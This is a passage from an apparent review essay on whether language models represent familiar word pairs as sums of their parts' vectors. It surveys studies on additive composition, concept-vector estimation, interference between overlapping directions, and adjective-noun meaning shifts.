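Models may combine all pairs in the same way but have learned more about the familiar ones. A model's training text probably includes many descriptions of snowmen as made of snow. The model could add "snow" and "man" as it adds "cactus" and "fish", and then retrieve a fact about snowmen that it doesn't have about cactus fish. In that case, the gap between familiar and novel compounds would reflect what the model has learned about them, not how it combines concepts.

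Some evidence suggests that recall plays a part. In *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, Coil and Shwartz (2023) asked GPT-3 to explain compounds. It did this almost perfectly on a standard set, but its explanations often overlapped substantially with web text, and such copying was less useful for novel compounds. High scores on familiar compounds are therefore weak evidence of skill at combining concepts.

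Defenders of the interpretation can reply that recalling a fact about a pair requires more than adding its parts. To retrieve a fact about snowmen, some part of the network has to respond to "snow" and "man" together in a way it doesn't respond to either word alone. When that part writes the fact into the residual stream, it adds an interaction term to the vector for "snowman". On this view, storing a fact about a pair is one way of giving the pair its own representation.

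The reply supports an interaction term but not a dedicated representation, because the recalled fact may consist of directions that many other things share. "Made of snow" is equally true of snowballs, so a model could add it to "snowman" without a direction reserved for snowmen. To find such a direction, researchers would have to subtract what "snowman" shares with "snowball" and similar words, then check whether anything stable remains.

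The compound-word neurons give the defenders somewhat better support. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at "security" cannot depend on a question that comes later in the text. The early neurons that respond to "social security" therefore join the two words before the model reaches the question. This shows that the joining isn't just a by-product of answering a question about the compound, though the model could still be recalling facts automatically.

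Pairs like "red car" would be a better test than compounds, because there are few facts to store about red cars in general. If the interaction term for such pairs grows with their frequency while the relatedness of their parts stays the same, stored facts are a poor explanation for it. If the term doesn't grow, the effects in compounds and idioms probably reflect stored facts about things like snowmen and social security. None of these studies made that comparison.

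## The view that familiar pairs are sums as well

The strongest form of this view holds that one fixed rule gives the vector for every regular pair, common or rare. The rule adds the vectors for "red" and "car", perhaps after putting each through a linear map that is the same for all pairs. A rule estimated from rare pairs should then predict common ones just as accurately. Any difference between the vector the rule gives and the actual one should be noise, reflect an idiom, or have no effect on the model's predictions.

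### Why a sum can act like "and"

Since the 1990s, researchers have represented phrases by summing the vectors of their words. The best-known explanation of why this works comes from Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. They used the skip-gram model, which learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. The model gives a context word c near a word w a probability proportional to exp(v · u), where v is the vector for w and u is a second vector that represents c as a context.

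Adding the vectors for "Russian" and "river" also adds their dot products with u, so the exponentials multiply, as they do when a language model scores the next token. The summed vector therefore predicts each context word in proportion to the product of the probabilities that "Russian" and "river" give it. A context word scores high only if both words make it likely, so the sum behaves like a logical AND.

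Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are only three context words. "Russian" gives "Moscow" a probability of 0.6, "Volga" 0.3 and "trout" 0.1, while "river" gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.05, which become 0.26, 0.52 and 0.22 after rescaling to sum to 1. "Volga" is not the most probable word in either original list, but it has more than half of the probability in the combined one.

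The learned vectors often behaved this way, though the examples are illustrations rather than a systematic test. "Vietnam" plus "capital" was nearest to "Hanoi", and "Czech" plus "currency" was nearest to "koruna". For "Russian" plus "river", the nearest entry was "Moscow", followed by "Volga River".

The same multiplication caused the error in the red wine vinegar example, where the product of two odds was too low by a factor of ten. The sum's prediction is right only if the two words affect the context independently. Trager and colleagues later stated this condition precisely for CLIP. They computed "ideal words", the vectors whose sums come closest to a whole table of phrase vectors, and proved that the sums are exact only if the factors are independent given any image. A blurred photo that could show either a tomato or a lime violates the condition, because learning that it shows a lime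 makes green more likely.

Mikolov and colleagues gave some phrases, such as "Air Canada", their own tokens instead of adding the words' vectors, because the words' meanings don't combine into an airline. To find such phrases automatically, they took the number of times two words occurred together, subtracted a small discount, and divided by the product of the words' separate counts. "This is" remained two words, although it is very common. This score measures how exclusively two words occur together, but in a later theorem, almost the same property is a reason to add their vectors.

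### A theorem about words that occur together

Tian, Okazaki and Inui (2015), in *The Mechanism of Additive Composition*, proved an upper limit on the error from adding word vectors. Each entry in their vectors reflects how often a particular context word appears near the target word. A phrase such as "tax rate" can have a vector too, if we treat it as one unit and count its neighbours. The theorem compares this phrase vector with the average of the vectors for "tax" and "rate", which points in the same direction as their sum. It assumes an infinitely large corpus, so there is no sampling error.

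Let π₁ be the share of occurrences of "rate" that are not next to "tax", and π₂ the share of occurrences of "tax" that are not next to "rate". If phrase vectors have length 1, the distance between the phrase vector and the average of the word vectors is at most

√((π₁² + π₂² + π₁π₂) / 2)

The proof starts from the fact that every occurrence of "rate" is either part of "tax rate" or not. The vector for "rate" is therefore approximately a mixture, with weight 1 − π₁ on the phrase vector and weight π₁ on a vector for all other uses of "rate". The same is true of "tax". Averaging the two word vectors reinforces the phrase vector, because it is in both mixtures. The vectors for the other uses, such as "interest rate" and "tax return", partly cancel out because they have little in common.

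This requires several assumptions about language:

- Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, which makes a word's frequency inversely proportional to its rank.
- The factor by which a target word raises the probability of a context word has a similar distribution, with a few very large values.
- The other uses of the two words are independent of each other, but each correlates positively with the phrase.
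- The vector entries compress the probabilities, as a logarithm or square root does. With raw probabilities, a few huge entries would dominate.

| How the two words occur | π₁ | π₂ | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| First word almost always elsewhere, second always with the first | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Almost always apart | 1 | 1 | 1.22 |

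Stronger collocation gives a better guarantee that a phrase is close to the sum of its parts. This points against the familiar-pair view, which expects common phrases to move away from that sum. Tian and colleagues conclude that addition is justified for frequent phrases as well as rare ones, because frequent phrases are usually strong collocations.

"Red car", however, is a common phrase whose words usually occur apart. Suppose one "car" in a thousand follows "red", and one "red" in a hundred comes before "car". The largest possible error is then 1.22, which is also the typical distance between a phrase vector and the average of two unrelated word vectors. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for "red car", though its guarantee is strong for names like "Burkina Faso", whose words rarely occur apart.

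If "Burkina" and "Faso" only ever occur together, both words and the phrase have almost the same contexts, and so almost the same vector. The proof that pairs are sums is strong for such names because each word's vector already represents the whole pair. This also weakens the case against dedicated representations, because someone who believes in them could accept the proof and reply that each word's vector is a dedicated representation of the pair.

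Tian and colleagues checked the bound on about 45,000 word pairs from the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. The bound approximately held for their count-based vectors with a logarithm or a square root, but not for vectors from skip-gram or GloVe, another popular method. It therefore doesn't even cover the vectors in Mikolov and colleagues' argument. The theorem also doesn't distinguish an idiom such as "white lie" from a regular phrase such as "high price". Evidence about transformers has to come from experiments.

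### Plain addition and a fitted linear map

These experiments test two claims. The first, plain addition, is that the vector for "red car" equals the sum of the vectors for "red" and "car" on their own. The second, a fitted linear map, is that it equals M × red + N × car + a constant, where researchers estimate the matrices M and N from many pairs and use the same matrices for every pair.

A fitted map is more flexible than plain addition, but it still has no interaction term. Replacing "red" with "blue" changes its prediction by the same amount whatever the noun. So if the map predicts "red car" and plain addition doesn't, that isn't evidence that the model has a dedicated representation of the pair. The model may represent "red" differently before a noun than in isolation. However, M and N contain so many adjustable numbers that they can also fit the peculiarities of individual pairs, so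 a fitted map is convincing only if it works on pairs that weren't used to fit it.

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested six rules for predicting a compound's vector from the vectors of its words. They used 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "waterfall", with BERT and three newer embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The rules were plain addition, weighted addition, entry-by-entry multiplication, dilation (which stretches one vector along the other), a fitted linear map, and a small neural network. For each rule, they measured the cosine between the predicted vector and the compound's actual vector. They also scored how clearly these cosines differed from those between random compounds, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation).

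| Embedding model | Cosine, plain addition | Cosine, fitted map | Separation from random, plain addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

Plain addition approximates the compound's vector surprisingly well in the three newer models. Weighting and dilation hardly improve on it, and multiplication fails in every model. BERT has the highest cosine for addition, but this is little evidence that addition works there, because random BERT compounds are almost as similar to each other. Even in the Google and Mistral models, where the cosine is 0.85, about 27 percent of the squared length of the compound's vector lies outside the direction of the sum.

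The small neural network could have learned interactions between the parts, but its cosines were no higher than those of the linear map, which suggests that there is no strong general rule for such interactions. Single compounds could still have components of their own, which no rule could predict from other compounds. The comparison may also overstate how well the linear map does, because the main text describes held-out test data only for the neural network. For the OpenAI model, the linear map has 6,144 inputs and fewer than 9,000 compounds to learn from, so it could overfit.

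Nagar and colleagues also made 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". With Mistral's model, plain addition reached a cosine of 0.862 on the new compounds and 0.854 on real ones. The fitted map reached 0.925 on the new compounds and 0.914 on real ones. Real compounds fit slightly worse, as the familiar-pair view predicts, but the gap is only about 0.01. Opaque words such as "hamstring" could explain that gap even if familiarity has no effect.

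This is the most direct evidence that familiar and novel pairs follow the same rule, at least on average. Nagar and colleagues also attribute the result to the models' architecture rather than their training data. That doesn't follow, because the models had learned about zoos and dough even if they had never seen the two words together. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require testing an untrained network.

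The result is compatible with Ciapparelli's finding that language models did worse on novel compounds. A high cosine shows only that the compound's vector resembles those of its parts, whereas Ciapparelli tested the relation between the parts. A model whose vector for "zoodough" mostly repeats those for "zoo" and "dough" would do well on the cosine test and poorly on Ciapparelli's.

Phrases such as "red ball" don't have the problem of unstated relations. Nagar and colleagues crossed 12 colours with 25 nouns and compared each phrase with several alternatives. In the Google and Mistral models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to "red ball" than the full statement "ball is red-colored" was, and almost as close as "red-colored ball". Nagar and colleagues didn't separate common phrases from rare ones, but the result supports addition for the kind of pair in dispute.

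### Models that add and models that don't

Whether addition works may depend on the model family. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) studied words that a model can read either as one token or as two, such as "limit", which can also be split into "li" and "mit". They added the vectors for the two pieces and compared the sum with the vector for the whole word.

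They allowed one linear map for all words, restricted to rotations and reflections so that it could not change lengths or angles. They fitted it on 2,745 words and tested it on another 687. For each test word, they checked whether the mapped sum was closer to the correct word than to any other.

Addition beat multiplication and absolute difference in all six models, but how well it worked varied greatly:

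- In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the sums matched the whole words well, even in late layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, they matched well at first and worse in later layers.
- In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, they matched moderately at the input and hardly at all after that.

When Peng and colleagues gave the Llama models both pieces in the same text and then added their vectors, the match became strong in the middle layers. The sum therefore seems to work only after Llama has processed the pieces together. The versions of these models without instruction tuning showed the same three patterns, so the differences probably arise in pre-training.

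A word with its own token is an extreme case of a familiar combination, since the model has a separate input vector for it. In Gemma 2, the sum of the vectors for its pieces could still identify it, so a word can have its own input vector and still be related to that sum. The fit was better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words without them, such as "progress". But the test requires only that the right word be the nearest to the sum, so much of the word's vector could still differ from it.

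### Addition within the space of meanings

An activation contains a word's spelling and grammar as well as its meaning, so a pair could differ from the sum even if the meanings add perfectly. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to separate these kinds of information in Llama 2 7B. They used attention heads from an earlier paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), which found that some heads copy the meanings of words and others copy exact tokens. They combined the weights of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads into one linear map and applied it to each word's activation.

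They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. On the raw activations, the correct word was the nearest neighbour 47 percent of the time, and applying the map raised this to 80 percent. The map still worked when they reduced it to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions, so these analogies depend on a fairly small part of the activation. For changes of form such as "code" to "coding", the token-copying heads worked better.

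An analogy is closely related to the four-way split. If Athens minus Greece exactly equals Beijing minus China, the interaction between "capital city" and the country is zero. Athens is a very familiar capital, so the result supports the view that familiar combinations can be sums. But the experiment used single words rather than phrases, and the nearest neighbour can be the correct word even if the two differences aren't exactly equal. The map could also have removed an interaction when it removed the spelling. A model might keep its representation of "red car" in directions that these heads don't copy.

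### Replacing an activation with the sum

A more demanding test replaces the model's actual activation with the additive prediction and checks whether the model's output changes. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, did this for personas and tasks, with prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". Xu calculated the prediction from four prompts, as in the four-way split but with "neither" as the baseline, and made the replacement at the last token of the prompt.

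Xu compared the model's next ten predictions with the originals using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. On 12 combinations in Gemma 2 2B, the median divergence rose with depth, from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. Xu treats values below 0.1 as essentially unchanged, so the sum works in early layers and fails in later ones. For the first two generated tokens, it still worked at layer 14. Two small Qwen2.5 models gave similar results, as did a set of 48 combinations in Gemma and one of the Qwen models.

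The interaction was often large even where replacing the activation did little harm. Xu suggests that the next layer's normalisation may remove some of the difference, but did not test this. Houghton and colleagues measured substantial interactions between words and grammatical classes. Supporters of the additive view can cite Xu's finding to reply that a large interaction need not have much influence on the output.

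However, the test may be too easy for the sum to pass. The persona's description is still in the prompt, and later layers can retrieve it through attention. In 24 longer outputs, Xu looked for words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer. They appeared in 16 of the original outputs and in 14 after Xu inserted the sum, but also in 15 after Xu subtracted the persona's effect at that position. Only deleting the persona from the prompt clearly reduced the count, to 1. This check therefore can't distinguish the right vector from a wrong one. The low KL values would also be more convincing if compared with the value for a deliberately wrong vector in the same position.

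Xu's last experiment rules out this possibility. Without the persona in the prompt, the median KL from the intended output was 3.05. Inserting the actual activation from the persona prompt reduced it to 2.64, and inserting the sum reduced it to 2.84. The sum therefore reduced the KL about half as much as the actual activation did, though neither reduction was large. Xu did not compare familiar persona-task combinations with unusual ones.

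### Definitions that don't add up

The clearest evidence against addition comes from mathematics, where definitions state the parts of a concept. For example, an abelian group is a group whose operation is commutative. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, Gangloff (2026) computed a vector for each of 201 mathematical concepts by averaging activations over texts about that concept and subtracting the average over all concepts.

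For each of 14 structures, Gangloff looked for the linear combination of the vectors for the parts in its definition that came closest to the structure's own vector. Each structure could have its own weights, which makes this a more lenient test than plain addition. The best combination still explained only about 20 percent of the squared length of the structure's vector. Combining the vectors for the same number of random concepts explained 12 to 17 percent.

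Gangloff also tested whether adding the same requirement always moves the vector in the same direction. For example, requiring inverses turns a monoid into a group, and a ring into a division ring. The cosine between changes that added the same requirement averaged only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for changes that added different requirements. Simple statistics of the words in the texts gave 0.17.

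Noise explains some of the poor fit. The vectors had a split-half reliability of about 0.70, meaning that estimates from two halves of the texts agreed imperfectly. By a rough calculation, this much noise in both the parts and the whole would reduce a perfect fit to about 50 percent, but not to 20 percent. Some lists of parts are also incomplete. The list for a metric space, for example, leaves out the symmetry of distance.

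These results don't show that familiarity creates the departures. Terms like "group" and "field" are common in mathematical writing, but the experiment didn't include rare structures for comparison. Gangloff attributes the departures to the method used to compute the concept vectors, because other vectors from the same models captured relations that these missed. A phrase like "red car" also names both its parts, whereas a text about fields need not mention inverses. The additive view may hold for phrases but not for concepts with their own names.

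### What a close fit can hide

A tiny interaction term can change a prediction. Suppose that the final activation for "red wine" has a length of 50, and that the vectors for the next words "vinegar" and "was" differ by a vector of length 1. An interaction of length 2.3 along that difference multiplies the odds of "vinegar" over "was" by e^2.3, or about ten, which is the correction the earlier example needed. If the interaction is at right angles to the sum, it accounts for only 0.2 percent of the activation's squared length, and the cosine between the sum and the actual activation is 0.999. Researchers who looked only at the cosine would conclude that "red wine" is a plain sum.

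Averages over many pairs can hide exceptions too. If 99 pairs have a cosine of 0.86 with their sums and one has a cosine of 0.5, the average falls only to 0.856. The familiar-pair view may be right even if there are only a few exceptions, because few pairs are common enough to justify their own direction. An average over thousands of compounds, most of them not especially common, could easily hide these exceptions.

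Tian and colleagues found a further problem with using average error to choose vectors. Of the four types of entry they tried, raw probabilities fit addition best, with the lowest average error, but the resulting vectors agreed least with people's judgements of phrase similarity. For compound nouns, the rank correlation with those judgements was 0.43, compared with 0.52 for logarithms.

To test the view properly, researchers could fit a linear map on rare pairs and apply it to common pairs with equally regular meanings. They could then replace the actual activations with the map's outputs at every position from which the model could recover the pair. If this harms the model's predictions after "red car" more than after "vermilion carburettor", the activations for familiar pairs contain useful information that the sum leaves out.

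## The view that relatedness, not familiarity, bends the sum

Suppose the sum failed for "red wine" and worked for "vermilion carburettor". The reason could be familiarity, but it could also be meaning, because wine is often red and carburettors are hardly ever vermilion. On the second explanation, a pair departs from the sum because its parts are close in meaning or typical of each other, and the model needs no representation reserved for the pair. Pairs that are only familiar or only related can distinguish the two explanations. If familiarity matters, "red car" should depart from the sum and "vermilion tomato" should not, while if relatedness matters, the reverse should hold.

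Relatedness could make a pair differ from the sum of its parts in several ways. Researchers may estimate the vectors of related concepts badly, so that the pair only seems to differ from the sum. The vectors may be accurate but overlap, so that the model confuses the two concepts when both are present. Or a word's meaning may depend on the word next to it, as "skilled" does in "skilled surgeon" and "skilled carpenter".

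### How co-occurrence distorts concept vectors

The usual estimate of the vector for red is the average activation over texts that mention something red, minus the average over texts that don't. This estimate is inaccurate if the first set of texts mentions cars more often than the second.

To see why, suppose the model is exactly additive. Every activation is a baseline m, plus a vector r if red is present, plus a vector c if a car is present. The two averages are then

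- with red: m + r + P(car | red) · c
- without red: m + P(car | not red) · c

where P(car | red) is the share of red texts that mention a car. Subtracting the second from the first gives

estimate for red = r + d · c, where d = P(car | red) − P(car | not red)

So the estimate for red includes d times the vector for car. By the same calculation, the estimate for car is c + d′ · r, where d′ = P(red | car) − P(red | not car).

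Now let a third of the texts mention red and a third mention a car, with cars in 60 percent of the red texts and 20 percent of the others. Both d and d′ are 0.4, and the two estimates add up to

(r + 0.4c) + (c + 0.4r) = 1.4(r + c)

The pair actually changes the activation by r + c, so the sum of the estimates is 40 percent too large. A researcher would conclude that the pair is not a sum, even though the model is exactly additive. The association between the words doesn't have to be strong to cause this error. Here, red and car occur together only 1.8 times as often as they would by chance.

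The error also makes separate concepts look alike. If r and c have the same length and are at right angles, their estimates have a cosine of 0.69. The sum of the estimates still points in the right direction because the two errors are the same size. A test that uses only the cosine between the sum and the pair would therefore not detect the problem. If cars are more common than red things in the texts, d is larger than d′ and the sum also tilts towards car.

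*ICON decomposition* describes an example from photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men.

 

The vectors for neckties and moustaches point in nearly the same direction, so pushing an image generator towards neckties also adds moustaches. *ICON decomposition* (2026) credits this result to Erogullari and colleagues. Concepts that rarely appear together can have vectors that point in opposing directions, such as moustaches and makeup in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025). For this pair, d is negative and the sum falls short instead of overshooting.

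The size of the error depends on the researcher's texts. If red and car each appear in one in a thousand texts, d is only about 0.1 even when the two occur together a hundred times more often than by chance. The error is largest in small, curated collections where each concept is common.

Because d measures association, the error can also create a false effect of familiarity. "Red" and "wine" are associated, so the estimate for each word includes part of the other's contribution, and this common phrase seems to depart from the sum. The error is smaller for a pair like "red car", which is common mainly because both words are common.

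The four-way split avoids the problem by using each combination equally often. Half of the red prompts and half of the others contain a car, so d is zero. The interactions Shu and Xu found with balanced prompts therefore need another explanation.

A different error affects both related and unrelated pairs. If researchers compare every concept with the same neutral texts, each vector also contains whatever the concept texts have in common. The sum of two vectors contains this shared part twice, while the vector for the pair contains it once. Gangloff found that mathematical concept vectors built this way had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.84 in four language models. Subtracting the average over all concepts largely corrects this error. Gangloff had already done so in the tests where definitions failed to add up, so the shared part doesn't explain that failure.

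### How much a better estimate helps

Joint regression can correct for co-occurrence. It predicts the activations from all the concept labels at once, so each concept gets only the change that the others don't account for. With enough data, it would recover r and c exactly in the red car example. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) measured how much this correction helps, though with images rather than text.

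They labelled photographs of objects for 256 visual concepts and trained a small network on top of an existing image model. To test addition, they took ten attributes of one photograph and scored each of 278 photographs by adding up its readings along the ten concept vectors. They then checked whether the original photograph was among the five highest-scoring.

| What the small network learned | How they estimated the vectors | Typical overlap (cosine) | Original in top five |
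| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To match images with captions | Difference of means | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| To match images with captions | Joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| To match images with captions | Joint regression, then forced to right angles | 0 | 65.7% |
| Also to separate the concepts | Joint regression | 0.057 | 72.8% |
| Also to do well on this kind of test | Joint regression | 0.104 | 82.2% |

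The correction removed about a third of the overlap but made almost no difference to addition. Training the network to separate the concepts helped much more, which suggests that the overlap in the embeddings was a bigger problem than the error in the estimates. However, the network with the best score had nearly twice as much overlap as the one trained for separation, so low overlap can help addition but isn't necessary for it.

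The test ranks photographs without comparing a pair's vector with a sum, so it would not detect a uniform overshoot of 40 percent. A correction that hardly changes the ranking could still greatly affect the measured interaction terms.

Accurate detection doesn't guarantee an accurate vector either. The difference-of-means vectors detected their own concepts better than the full ConceptBasis method's vectors did, scoring 0.907 compared with 0.868, where 0.5 is chance. Including some beard in a necktie vector can make it a better necktie detector.

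In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied the correlation between concepts such as positive sentiment and science. They changed only the data used to find the concepts, not the two language models (Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B), so any deterioration came from the estimates of the concepts.

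Linear probes tracked the true labels about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse, as did most other methods. The correlation in the red car example is 0.4, so it would have had little effect on these probes' scores. This is consistent with the derivation, because the study measured how well each probe tracked its concept, and a distorted vector can still track its concept well.

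Mueller and colleagues also tested combinations by steering, or changing a model's activations to strengthen a concept. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Strengthening one feature usually affected several concepts, and in most cases the side effects totaled about three times the intended effect.

Strengthening two features at once, however, had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00), even when the autoencoder had learned from data with a correlation of 0.9. So one concept can spill over into others even when their effects simply add. But the experiment set each feature to five times its normal maximum, which is unnaturally strong, and it didn't examine the activations that the models themselves produce for related pairs.

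### When overlapping vectors interfere

Two accurately estimated vectors can overlap and still add exactly, but the overlap changes what a later layer reads from the sum. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between those for a concise and an expert tone. If all four vectors have length 1, adding casual and empathetic gives a reading of 1.46 along the casual direction instead of 1, while adding concise and expert gives only 0.55 along the concise direction. For this reason, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) considers plain addition safe only for well-separated vectors.

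A model could correct for the overlap by reading each concept along a direction at right angles to the other's vector, as with "cat" and "happy", but this makes the reading more sensitive to noise. If the cosine between the two vectors is ρ, the correction multiplies the noise variance by 1 / (1 − ρ²), which is about 1.3 for a cosine of 0.46 and 5.3 for a cosine of 0.9.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this sensitivity to predict which combinations a model will get wrong. Lu and colleagues argue that real models' readings are less accurate than Garg and colleagues proved possible, so the models should make more mistakes when the features they need are close together.

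Their interference score for two concepts is half the absolute cosine between the concepts' vectors. For more than two, they add up each concept's absolute cosines with the others and divide the largest total by the number of concepts. They computed the score without running the model on the combination.

For a question such as "the birth year of the author of *1984*", the parts are "the author of *1984*" and "the birth year of George Orwell". The researchers took the activation at the last token of each. They then grouped activations with similar backgrounds, such as the same type of prompt, and subtracted each group's average. For the two-step and foreign-language questions, they kept only cases where the model could handle the parts.

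| Task | What they compared | Correlation of interference with correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up commands such as "jump twice", in small models trained from scratch | Average activations for the words | −0.04 to −0.28 |
| Two-step questions, in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 14B and OLMo 7B | Activations for the two single questions | −0.21, −0.21 and −0.15 |
| Facts in ten languages other than English, in Llama 3.2 3B | Activation for the English question and the main directions of text in the other language | −0.08 (Chinese) to −0.29 (Dutch) |

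These correlations have the predicted sign, but they are weak. With a correlation of −0.21, interference accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in whether the model answers a question correctly. When Lu and colleagues grouped the two-step questions by interference and compared the groups' average accuracies, the correlation was about −0.86 (0.885 in an appendix, where the groups are in reverse order). Averaging removes most of the variation between single questions, so the angle predicts the average accuracy of a large group much better than it predicts whether the model will fail a single question.

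The result also depends on subtracting the group averages. Without that step, the correlation for Llama's two-step questions was +0.18. Lu and colleagues explain that typical angles and accuracies differ between types of question, and that the trend is still negative within each type. This is plausible, and it resembles the shared component that Gangloff found. But the evidence for interference then depends on the choice of groups, and the researchers chose the groups for this model by eye.

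The scores might reflect something other than interference between concepts. They compare whole activations, which also contain information about the book and author. A small angle could mean that two questions share a topic, or that the model processes them in a similar way. The evidence for interference would be stronger if moving one vector away from the other improved accuracy, but the study reports only correlations.

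Familiarity is another possible explanation. For the made-up commands, Lu and colleagues could count everything in the training data, and interference predicted failures better than word frequency or co-occurrence in 11 of 13 settings. They also trained 75 models on identical data with different random starting points. On average, a model's own angles predicted its failures slightly better than the other models' angles did, ranking 42 out of 75, where higher is better and chance is 38. So the angles contain some information that the training data alone does not determine. There was no such check for the large language models, which may simply do better on familiar questions.

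Even if interference causes these failures, it doesn't explain why a pair would depart from the sum. Lu and colleagues assume that the activation is a sum of features and that the model misreads this sum. A related pair's activation could therefore be exactly the sum of its parts and still lead to mistakes. A misreading might create an interaction term in later layers, but Lu and colleagues didn't examine the activations for the combined questions.

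### Adjectives that change with their nouns

A change of meaning is a more direct reason for a pair to depart from the sum. *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) uses the example of a good knife, which is good as a knife and not in an absolute sense. A good knife is sharp, and a good pianist plays well. In a plain sum, "good" contributes the same vector to both phrases, so the sum doesn't specify which kind of goodness is meant. A later layer can compute that from "good" and "knife" together, which adds an interaction term.

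The phrase does not have to be common for this to happen. Few people have read about a skilled undertaker, but most can guess what one is skilled at. If models make the same inference, "skilled undertaker" should differ from the sum of its parts about as much as "skilled surgeon" does.

Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, tested this in BERT and similar models, which are now several generations old. They sorted adjectives into four types:

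- "French" makes the same contribution whatever the noun.
- "Tall" has a standard that depends on the noun, since a tall five-year-old is not a tall basketball player.
- "Skilled" refers to an activity that depends on the noun.
- "Alleged" leaves open whether the noun applies at all.

They put the adjectives into sentences such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and changed only the profession. In all four models, the adjective's vector changed least for words like "French", more for words like "tall", still more for words like "skilled" and most for words like "alleged". When they changed the person's name instead, the differences between the types of adjective disappeared. Swapping "surgeon" for "carpenter" therefore changes the vector for "skilled" more than the vector for "French", which is an interaction between adjective and noun.

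To see whether the change follows a rule, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained two linear maps to predict the adjective's final vector. One used only the adjective's input vector, and the other also used the noun's. They trained both on Simple English Wikipedia, leaving out the professions used in the test. They also tried invented nouns, artificial input vectors that resembled those of real nouns but matched no word. The table shows how much including the noun improved the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors.

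| Model and nouns | "French" type | "Tall" type | "Skilled" type | "Alleged" type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilRoBERTa trained on paraphrases, real nouns | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.113 |
| The same, invented nouns | −0.035 | −0.008 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| BERT-large, real nouns | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| BERT-large, invented nouns | −0.035 | −0.031 | −0.024 | −0.025 |

The noun improves predictions more for "skilled" than for "French", which is evidence of an interaction. An improvement in one column alone would not be, because a linear map has no interaction term. The difference between the adjectives is clear in the model trained on paraphrases and partly remains with invented nouns, which cannot have been in any model's training data. In BERT-large the difference is faint, and invented nouns make every prediction worse. In RoBERTa-large, even real nouns don't help.

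BERT's vectors for words like "skilled" still varied more than those for words like "French" when the nouns were invented, so this kind of interaction does not require familiarity with the phrase. But only the model trained on paraphrases showed a rule that carried over to new nouns.

Unlike BERT, models that read left to right can show the change of sense only at "surgeon" or later. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect such models to represent adjectives very differently.

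A later study, *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), addressed a different question using 12 larger models that read from left to right, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One of its tests involves distinguishing valid inferences, such as from "red car" to "red vehicle", from invalid ones, such as from "small elephant" to "small animal". A linear classifier trained on the models' activations did this better than chance, usually best in the middle layers. The models' own answers were poor, scoring between 33 and 43 out of 100.

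This is only weak evidence that an adjective's representation changes with its noun. The right answer depends largely on whether the adjective is like "red" or like "small", and the classifier could detect that without information about the noun. A direct test would compare the interaction at "surgeon" in "skilled surgeon" with that in "French surgeon", using both common and rare professions.

On this account, "red car" should be close to a sum, because colours mostly behave like "French". That fits Nagar and colleagues' finding that addition works well for phrases like "red ball". But even colours have exceptions. Red hair is closer to orange than red paint is, however often a model has read the phrase.

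### Where the overlap comes from

Those who think familiarity matters can accept that overlapping vectors cause trouble but argue that co-occurrence in the training text produced the overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* supports this argument with a small network trained to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Words that often appeared together received overlapping vectors, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles".

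If overlap helps with concepts that belong together, related pairs do not necessarily suffer the most from interference. Lu and colleagues found a hint of this in OLMo and Qwen. Accuracy on two-step questions tended to fall as interference rose, but the questions with the very highest interference did not quite follow this trend, and the researchers suggest that overlap may have helped there.

Relatedness in meaning is also closely tied to how often words occur together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that links nouns to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". The closer two words were in WordNet, the more often they occurred together relative to chance. From this pattern alone, the researchers predicted how the words' vectors would be arranged, and the prediction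 matched both word2vec and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score its output words. A study that finds an effect of relatedness may therefore be measuring an effect of how often the model has seen the words together.

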